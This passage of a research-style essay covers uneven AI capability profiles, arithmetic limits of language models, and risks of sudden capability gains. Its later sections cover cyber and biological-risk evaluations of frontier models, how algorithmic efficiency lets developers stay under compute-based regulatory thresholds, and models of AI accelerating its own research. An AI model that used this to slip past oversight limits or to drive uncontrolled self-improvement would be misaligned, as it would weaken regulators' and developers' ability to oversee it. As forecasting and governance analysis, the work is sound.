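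These percentages probably overstate how well the single number summarizes a model's abilities. The models range from early, weak ones to the best of 2025, and almost any measure would separate those. Predicting which of two leading models is better at a particular task is harder. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and leave out most of what people do at work.

More importantly, a common factor doesn't make the frontier less jagged. The formula gives every benchmark its own difficulty, which doesn't have to match how hard people find the test. A counting test that a child could pass can have a higher D than a graduate physics exam. The good fit shows that models share much of the same profile and improve along it together. The shared failures in the visual tests also support this. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, typically 80 percent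 of them failed for the same reason.

Some of what the single number leaves out is specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images to test geographical knowledge. Gemini models showed the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI separately analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers capture most of the variation. The first measures general capability. The second, which he named "Claudiness", measures strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

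*Humanity's First Exam* still shows traces of that profile. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon both passed 83 percent of the reasoning and language families, but Claude was 14 points behind on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 15 behind on vision. The reasoning and language score is based on only 18 families, so the tie may be luck.

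## Whether algorithm histories predict AI capability profiles

The algorithm histories might explain these uneven profiles, and perhaps predict how they will change. The argument has three parts:

1. Classical problems improved at very different rates, for causes that researchers can identify.
2. The same causes act on the tasks people give to AI.
3. AI should therefore advance unevenly, in a partly predictable pattern.

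The first premise has the best support. Most of the trouble lies in the second.

### Why classical problems improved unevenly

Five causes explain much of the unevenness in the histories, and each suggests something about AI:

| Cause | Example | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The best method is already optimal | Sorting | No faster methods, but the task is already easy |
| The problem resists approximation | Max Cut | Unavoidable errors on the hardest inputs |
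| Real inputs have structure | Satisfiability | Better results in practice than in theory |
| Gains grow with size | Factoring | The largest systems gain the most |
| Some problems get more effort | Chess | Strong results where developers concentrate |

Researchers mostly worked out these causes afterwards. In advance they often guessed wrong, as with the exponent of matrix multiplication.

The table also shows why a record of speedups can't predict a capability profile by itself. Sorting and the exact travelling salesman problem would both count as not improving in Sherry and Thompson's survey, but sorting is nearly optimal and the other is still intractable, so they suggest opposite things about AI. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that almost all the language models it tested sorted numbers perfectly, whereas nobody expects a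 language model to find the shortest route through 85,900 stops without external tools. Predicting capabilities from these histories therefore requires knowing why progress on each problem stopped.

### Why fixed compute implies approximation

Li and colleagues argue explicitly for the second premise. A neural network of a given size does a fixed number of calculations, or a multiple of that number if it reasons before answering. Computers with enough extra time can solve problems they can't solve with less. This is the time hierarchy theorem, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) traces to Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965. So for any fixed amount of computing, some problems can't be solved, and a network can only approximate their answers.

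Li and colleagues then point out that few problems in their survey have approximate methods with guarantees. If the surveyed problems are typical of what people want computed, or are essential steps in it, few of the functions that networks learn will have guarantees either. AI systems could then be less robust than the exact programs they replace.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". The survey covers precisely stated problems with exact answers, while many tasks for AI, such as summarising a contract, have no exact answer to approximate. The theorem also implies errors only on large enough inputs, so a network could in principle memorise the product of every pair of three-digit numbers.

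The work a Transformer does in one pass grows with the square of the input's length, according to *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026). But the number of layers stays fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a proof that Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Another proof concerns chains of lookups, such as finding the manager of someone's manager's manager. If the chain has as many links as the network has layers, the network must become much wider as the input grows.

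### Multiplying long numbers without tools

Long multiplication is a good test because its step count is known and anyone can check the answers. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers takes 9 digit products, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, made small language models answer at once, with no room for working. Gemma-4-E2B, an open model from Google, got these results:

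| Digits in the two numbers | Digit products | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 0.8% |

If every digit product carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would fall from 40 percent with four products to about 6 percent with twelve. Actual accuracy fell faster than that.

The errors look like approximation. When another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1 percent on average. This may explain an odd 2024 result, described in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), in which language models could find the first digit of a product but not the last. For a person the last digit is much easier, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But an answer off by 1 percent usually has the right first digit and can easily have the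 wrong last one.

This fits the second premise so far, but the difficulty depends heavily on how a network learns. Fixed-depth circuits can multiply, so the TC⁰ limit doesn't rule out multiplication in a single pass. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers stayed below 1 percent accuracy on four-digit products after standard training, because they did not learn to store partial results and retrieve them later. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that one addition to the training raised a two-layer model's accuracy to 99 percent.

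How a network represents numbers also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a 321-parameter network that multiplied numbers 683 times longer than those it had trained on, without error. Its layout put the digits for each step in neighbouring cells. None of these experiments made multiplication itself less complex.

### What happens when models can reason first

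Models that write out their reasoning have improved quickly at multiplication. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit products right but only 4 percent of four-digit ones, according to research cited in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, found three models in June 2026 that got every product right, up to nine digits by nine. No model had passed the nine-digit test a year earlier, but that comparison is unreliable because the tester's software had rounded the expected answer.

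A larger test followed in October. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave language models 20 problems at each of several lengths, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. Some of the scores out of 20 were:

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 15-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
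| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

Within each operation, accuracy tends to fall as the numbers get longer, as expected from the number of steps required. But step counts don't correctly predict which operation will be less accurate. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications plus the additions, which is more work than the 100 column additions in a 100-digit sum. Yet gpt-oss-120b got every 10-digit product right and only half of the 100-digit sums. Long strings of digits seem to cause errors that the step count doesn't explain, perhaps because models lose their place.

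The models also failed in two ways. In nine of its ten failures on 100-digit sums, gpt-oss-120b ran out of tokens after using more than 300 per column. All the errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers that looked just like correct ones. If slips occur independently, getting 19 of 20 thousand-digit sums right implies about one slip in 20,000 columns, while an exact program makes none.

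### How much the approximation argument rules out

Li and colleagues' argument concerns worst-case guarantees. Like satisfiability solvers, language models can do much better on typical cases by exploiting the structure of those cases. When Patil and colleagues asked models to add up many copies of the same number, Llama 3 8B began failing at 25 copies. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated the sum as a multiplication and still had perfect accuracy at 300.

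Longer reasoning also removes much of the theoretical limit. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so the text can serve as working memory and the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that this lets Transformers solve problems in classes larger than TC⁰, including the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

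Patil and colleagues' own results show how a temporary weakness can be mistaken for a permanent limit. Their seven models, including DeepSeek V3, could all add up 12 single-digit products but began to fail somewhere between 20 and 30. Because models of very different sizes failed at the same point, Patil and colleagues attributed the limit to the Transformer architecture. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning at length, correctly solved all 20 of the 20-digit multiplications, each of which involves 400 single-digit products. The earlier limit was probably not a fixed property of the architecture.

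However, reasoning can take many tokens. In the 2025 tests of numeracy, models used 5,000 to 30,000 on a single calculation. Reasoning also doesn't restore the guarantee. Mohsenvand proved that when each step can depend on all the earlier ones, no finite set of tests can certify a model for every problem length, since a network could pass them all and still fail on a longer problem. The proof doesn't show that any particular model will fail.

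It is possible to guarantee correct answers if each step uses only a small part of the working. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do arithmetic using only three cells of a page at a time. Its procedures can produce only 2,446 different views, so he could check them all. If the surrounding software is correct, the model is therefore exact on numbers of any length. It solved all 220 problems in the comparison, while the original model solved at most 23.

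For most users, the simplest solution is to have the model write and run an ordinary program. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for large calculations. The remaining risk is that the model specifies the wrong calculation. A conversational version of Mohsenvand's system mistranslated about 7 percent of word problems.

Algorithm histories also matter more directly when AI systems use tools. An AI system that calls a satisfiability solver gets that solver's strengths and weaknesses, including its exponential worst cases. For tasks that reduce to a precisely stated problem, the second premise is then true almost by definition. For other tasks, such as judging an argument or describing a picture, there may be no suitable program to call.

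### General models improve on many tasks at once

A faster sorting algorithm doesn't help factor numbers, but a better language model is usually better at most tasks. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. They estimate that the best models' capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, so if one benchmark is 1.1 units harder than another, the best models should reach 50 percent on it about two years later.

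In this picture, capabilities are uneven mostly because models master some tasks later than others. Algorithm histories could at best help predict how difficult each task is, not the rise in general capability that lets models master more of them. Effort on a particular task also matters less with general models, since they can improve at tasks nobody worked on. It still matters at the margin, as the differences between Claude and Gemini models suggest.

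Christiano defended a broader use of the histories in the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He argued that if doubling research effort doubles performance in several domains, that is evidence that something similar holds for neural networks. He had seen no evidence that machine learning research progresses differently from research in other fields. He also expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, satisfiability, factoring and image classification more than multiplication. His argument is reasonable for the average pace of progress, but it doesn't help predict which tasks AI will master first.

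### Speed, ability and human difficulty

Most speedup histories record how much more efficient algorithms became, whereas a capability profile records whether an AI system gets the right answer. When the system has a fixed budget of steps, a method that needs too many will fail, so efficiency affects which problems it can solve. gpt-oss-120b failed on long sums for this reason, and a more efficient way of reasoning would probably have turned many of those failures into successes.

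The connection is much weaker for vision. Longer reasoning barely helped Gemini 4 Carbon with visual questions, so its main problem was probably not a lack of reasoning steps. Speedup histories are of little use for predicting errors that extra computing doesn't fix.

People also call AI jagged by comparing it with themselves, and complexity theory doesn't explain why people find one task easier than another. It describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Counting mugs in a photograph is easy for people because they see well, which a count of computational steps doesn't reflect. Even a perfect theory of which tasks are hard for AI couldn't predict where its abilities will surprise people without a similar theory of which tasks are hard for people.

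Complexity theory suggests that AI will not reliably find exact solutions to the largest and worst cases of intractable problems. This is its clearest prediction, and also its least surprising. People and ordinary software can't reliably solve these cases either, so such failures don't make AI look jagged.

### Checkable answers and familiar tasks

One rival explanation is that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can then generate endless practice problems and reward the model for correct results. Combined with earlier results, a rough comparison looks like this:

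| Task | Few steps | Answer easy to check automatically | Results of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 20-digit numbers | No | Yes | Strong |
| Research mathematics with definite answers | No | Yes | Strong |
| Grading philosophical arguments | Unclear | No | Weak |
| Counting objects in a picture | Yes | Yes, once someone has labelled it | Relatively weak |

Checkability fits the first three rows, and step count fits poorly. But people remember these examples because they are surprising, so the sample is biased against any explanation based on how easy a task seems. Counting objects fits neither explanation. Performance there may depend on how the image is presented to the network, much as multiplication depended on the layout of the digits.

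Checkability partly overlaps with complexity theory, which has long studied problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring. But AI developers care about checking answers during training, and a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still provide excellent practice for a model.

Another possibility is that models do best on tasks that are common in their training data. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on arithmetic in base 10 and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The numbers had up to ten digits, and each model made 32 attempts at every problem. In base-10 addition, the models solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40 percent of problems remained unsolved, the highest share for any combination of base and operation.

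The school method works the same way in base 7 as in base 10, and base 7 has a smaller multiplication table, so unfamiliarity is a natural explanation for the worse results in base 7. But a model might also convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which adds steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

Patil and colleagues' work has the same problem. They ranked mathematical operations from negation to powers by both how often each appears in training data and how much computation it takes. The ranking matched the results of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a correlation of 0.86, but this doesn't show which of the two factors predicted the results. The model got all the logarithms right despite their fairly high rank, probably because it had memorised common cases such as ln(1) = 0, so familiarity explains this result better than complexity does.

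For everyday tasks, checkability and familiarity probably predict AI's strengths better than complexity does. Complexity seems more useful for predicting how accuracy on a single kind of task falls as problems grow.

### Whether anyone has tested the link

No study appears to have compared how fast a problem's algorithms improved with how well AI systems do on it. The closest study is *LLM Complexity* (2026), which ranks twelve algorithmic tasks for five language models, using their accuracy on each task at different token budgets. A task counts as simple if a model does well on it with few tokens.

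These rankings agreed across models better than rankings by peak accuracy did, which suggests that models share an order of difficulty. That order need not match classical complexity. On search problems, models often used rules of thumb to pick a few likely candidates, so input size made little difference, whereas an exhaustive search would take far longer on larger inputs.

A direct test could use the problem families from Sherry and Thompson's survey. Researchers would give several generations of models problems of different sizes, without tools, and disguise some of the problems to reduce the benefit of familiarity. They could then check whether step counts, approximation limits or past speedups predict accuracy better than checkability and frequency in training data. To test the third premise, they would have to publish the predicted order before the next generation of models came out.

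## What uneven progress implies for sudden capability gains

A sudden gain in AI capabilities could be dangerous because companies and governments would have little time to prepare. Uneven algorithmic progress could cause a sudden gain in three ways. AI could leap ahead in one dangerous skill while its average ability rises smoothly. A better algorithm could arrive when powerful computers are already available to run it. Or AI systems could speed up the research that improves them.

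### A jump in one dangerous skill

If an index gives equal weight to 20 skills, and a new model is two years ahead of the trend in one of them and on trend in the rest, the index is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, ahead of trend. Nobody would notice that in noisy data, so anyone worried about a particular skill has to track it separately.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so risky that it first gave the model to organisations that would use it to secure software.

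Seven months is a small jump compared with the four years that chess programs gained in 2008. But hacking abilities were improving so quickly that even a few months' lead could matter. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran that test, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

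The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than better models. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

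An attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them. If models could already find flaws, exploiting them was the missing step, and a jump in ability there matters more than the same jump elsewhere. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds 95 percent of the time on four of them but only 5 percent of the time on the fifth. The model completes about 4 percent of attacks. Raising its success rate on the fifth step to 95 percent raises the total to about 77 percent.

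Greater compute may also explain much of the jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he considers the renewed ability to train larger models effectively a trend break itself.

A missing step could also make biological risks hard to predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

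Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.2, was still below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a test in which teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability, since someone may find a way around the remaining weaknesses. If poor judgement keeps the feasibility scores low, they could stay low and then rise sharply with little warning.

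### Better algorithms on existing computers

In chess, modern software could match an older program with a hundredth or less of the compute, so there was a large hardware overhang. An overhang could matter more for AI because training a model takes far more compute than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on just a few. If each copy needs eight GPUs, a company with 100,000 could run 12,500 copies as soon as training ended. A new ability could therefore go from nonexistent to widespread very quickly.

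Using an overhang still takes time if the better algorithm is a training method. gw attributes OpenAI's 2026 progress partly to spare computing capacity and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. In gw's account, OpenAI used its overhang over several months, through a few progressively larger runs.

The benefit would also be larger for companies with more compute. Suppose one company has 100 times as much compute as a rival, and both adopt a new training method. If the method gives a 3-fold gain at every scale, the first company's lead stays at 100-fold. But if the gain grows with scale as the Transformer's did, the first company gets about five times as large a gain as its rival, and its lead in effective compute grows to roughly 500-fold. A gain that grows with scale makes it less likely that a small group with one lucky idea could pull far ahead,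 a possibility Grace considered.

Large computing budgets also make such methods easier to discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical in which nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a bad implementation might then be 100 times more efficient than older networks rather than 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice the gain. So several large companies might find the same method around the same time, and none would gain a long lead.

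### How efficiency gains weaken compute limits

Some rules use training compute as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold. If a model takes C operations to train today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, an equally capable model will take C / g^t operations after t years.

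Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' work to compare two rates for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, these rates give:

| Years from now | Operations at 1.9-fold a year (13-month doubling) | Operations at 3.3-fold a year (7-month doubling) |
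|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ |

An equally capable model would fall below the EU threshold after about 43 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

The slower rate may suit a strict cap on the size of training runs better, since developers under a cap could not reach the scales where the largest gains appear. Forethought concludes that such caps would work better than people had thought. But its slower rate applies at 10¹⁸ operations, far below the EU threshold, and comes almost entirely from the invention of the Transformer.

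At Scher's catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold in less than seven months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at a rate of 3-fold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if a single consumer GPU can eventually train a dangerous model.

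Developers can also increase a model's abilities without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions letting a model reason for longer, training on another model's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting it may also slow efficiency gains.

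Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as a shared safety measure instead. According to Kaplan, companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient pretraining wouldn't weaken such a limit, because loss measures the result and not the compute used to get it. But Lorica reports two problems that Anthropic identified: companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or spend the waiting time finding better training methods. When the limit changed, they might then apply several years of unused ideas at once, much as CPLEX's developers did in 1998, and capabilities could jump.

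### AI that improves its own algorithms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, which is its capability, and it produces ν units of work per unit of compute on those tasks, which is its efficiency. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

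- Progress: dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)
- Tasks only people can do: 1 − α = A^(−μ)
- Efficiency: ν = c × A^η

R is total research output, and δ and c are constants. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find, and a λ below 1 means researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponents μ and η measure how strongly better technology increases capability and efficiency. The parameter σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, which is impossible at σ = 0.

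Progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research AI can do with the same compute. Even with unlimited compute, research would be limited because people still have to do some of the tasks, and each doubling must more than double that limit too.

The slower of the two kinds of progress, efficiency or capability, limits overall progress. If only the efficiency condition holds, AI does its own tasks more and more efficiently, but people still have to finish theirs. If only the capability condition holds, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

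Tadepalli estimates each side by comparing past progress with the growth of research staff. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms that is 0.92 and 0.86, so each doubling of research brought 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, doublings of efficiency. The estimate for capability, based on METR's time horizons, is 3.45. Both are above 1, but efficiency only just, and the uncertainty is large. In 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, the results were:

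| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of such an acceleration. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates, but in none of those with the slowest fifth.

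Scale-dependent gains are a serious problem for the estimate because it is meant to describe progress with fixed compute, and some of the efficiency data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. At Forethought's fixed-compute rate, a doubling every 13 months, the efficiency return would be about 0.74, and the condition would fail. But that rate describes training, and Tadepalli's model depends mainly on the cost of running AI researchers. Data on running costs get half the weight in the 1.07 estimate, but they cover only a few open models over a short period.

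The two analyses also have different policy implications. At the central estimate in Tadepalli's model, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. But if more compute makes better algorithms easier to find, governments would struggle to slow efficiency progress while letting training runs grow.

### Tasks that only people can do

With L human researchers, total research output can't exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), no matter how much work AI does on its own tasks. To see the effect, suppose there are 100 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of 10,000 more. Tadepalli's equations give the following output, measured in human researchers:

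| Share of research AI can do | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 550 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 6,800 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 9,100 |
| All | 10,100 | 10,100 |

At σ = 0, when AI can do 90 percent of the research, output is still only a tenth of what it would be with full automation. If the remaining 10 percent consists of many separate tasks that AI learns one by one, output rises step by step. But if it all depends on one skill, such as judging which experiments are worth running, a single new model could raise output tenfold, because the overhang of AI labour created by that bottleneck would become usable all at once.

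At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central assumption, the last step raises output by only about half. Nobody has estimated σ for this kind of research, so the size of any final jump is very uncertain.

Uneven abilities could make the bottleneck last longer than Tadepalli's calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length. If tasks that need judgement remain hard for AI as time horizons grow, people will have to keep doing them. Meanwhile, AI could become more efficient at everything else, which would make the eventual jump larger.

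Even after AI can do the last human research task, a shortage of compute for experiments could limit research. Tadepalli's model leaves out this compute and is not designed to describe fully automated research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of some research without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but not a shortage that appears later.

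### How abrupt an acceleration would be

Accelerating progress can still be slow. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the lower of the two returns. Suppose this already applies and the first doubling takes a year. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 5 percent less time than the last, and the growth rate takes more than ten years to double. If r is 2.21, near the top of the estimated range, each doubling takes less than half as long as the last, and the equations give unlimited progress in under two years. Real limits would prevent this, but people would have little time to react.

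Holding compute fixed would also remove much of today's growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year from better chips, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms. Combined, that is about 11-fold growth a year, with algorithms accounting for 45 percent of the doublings. Without more or better chips, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to maintain the current pace. The paper suggests that the future may look more like a series of large changes than a single leap.

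The evidence that AI is already accelerating its own development is also open to dispute. METR estimates that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by about 1.9-fold, and perhaps as much as 3-fold, according to Mowshowitz. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The two companies may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. If so, two separate improvements could look like one continuing acceleration.

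AI capabilities could change abruptly even if the index doesn't jump. Davidson observes that a moderate rise in the index recently brought a large increase in the useful research work AI could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its safety assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.
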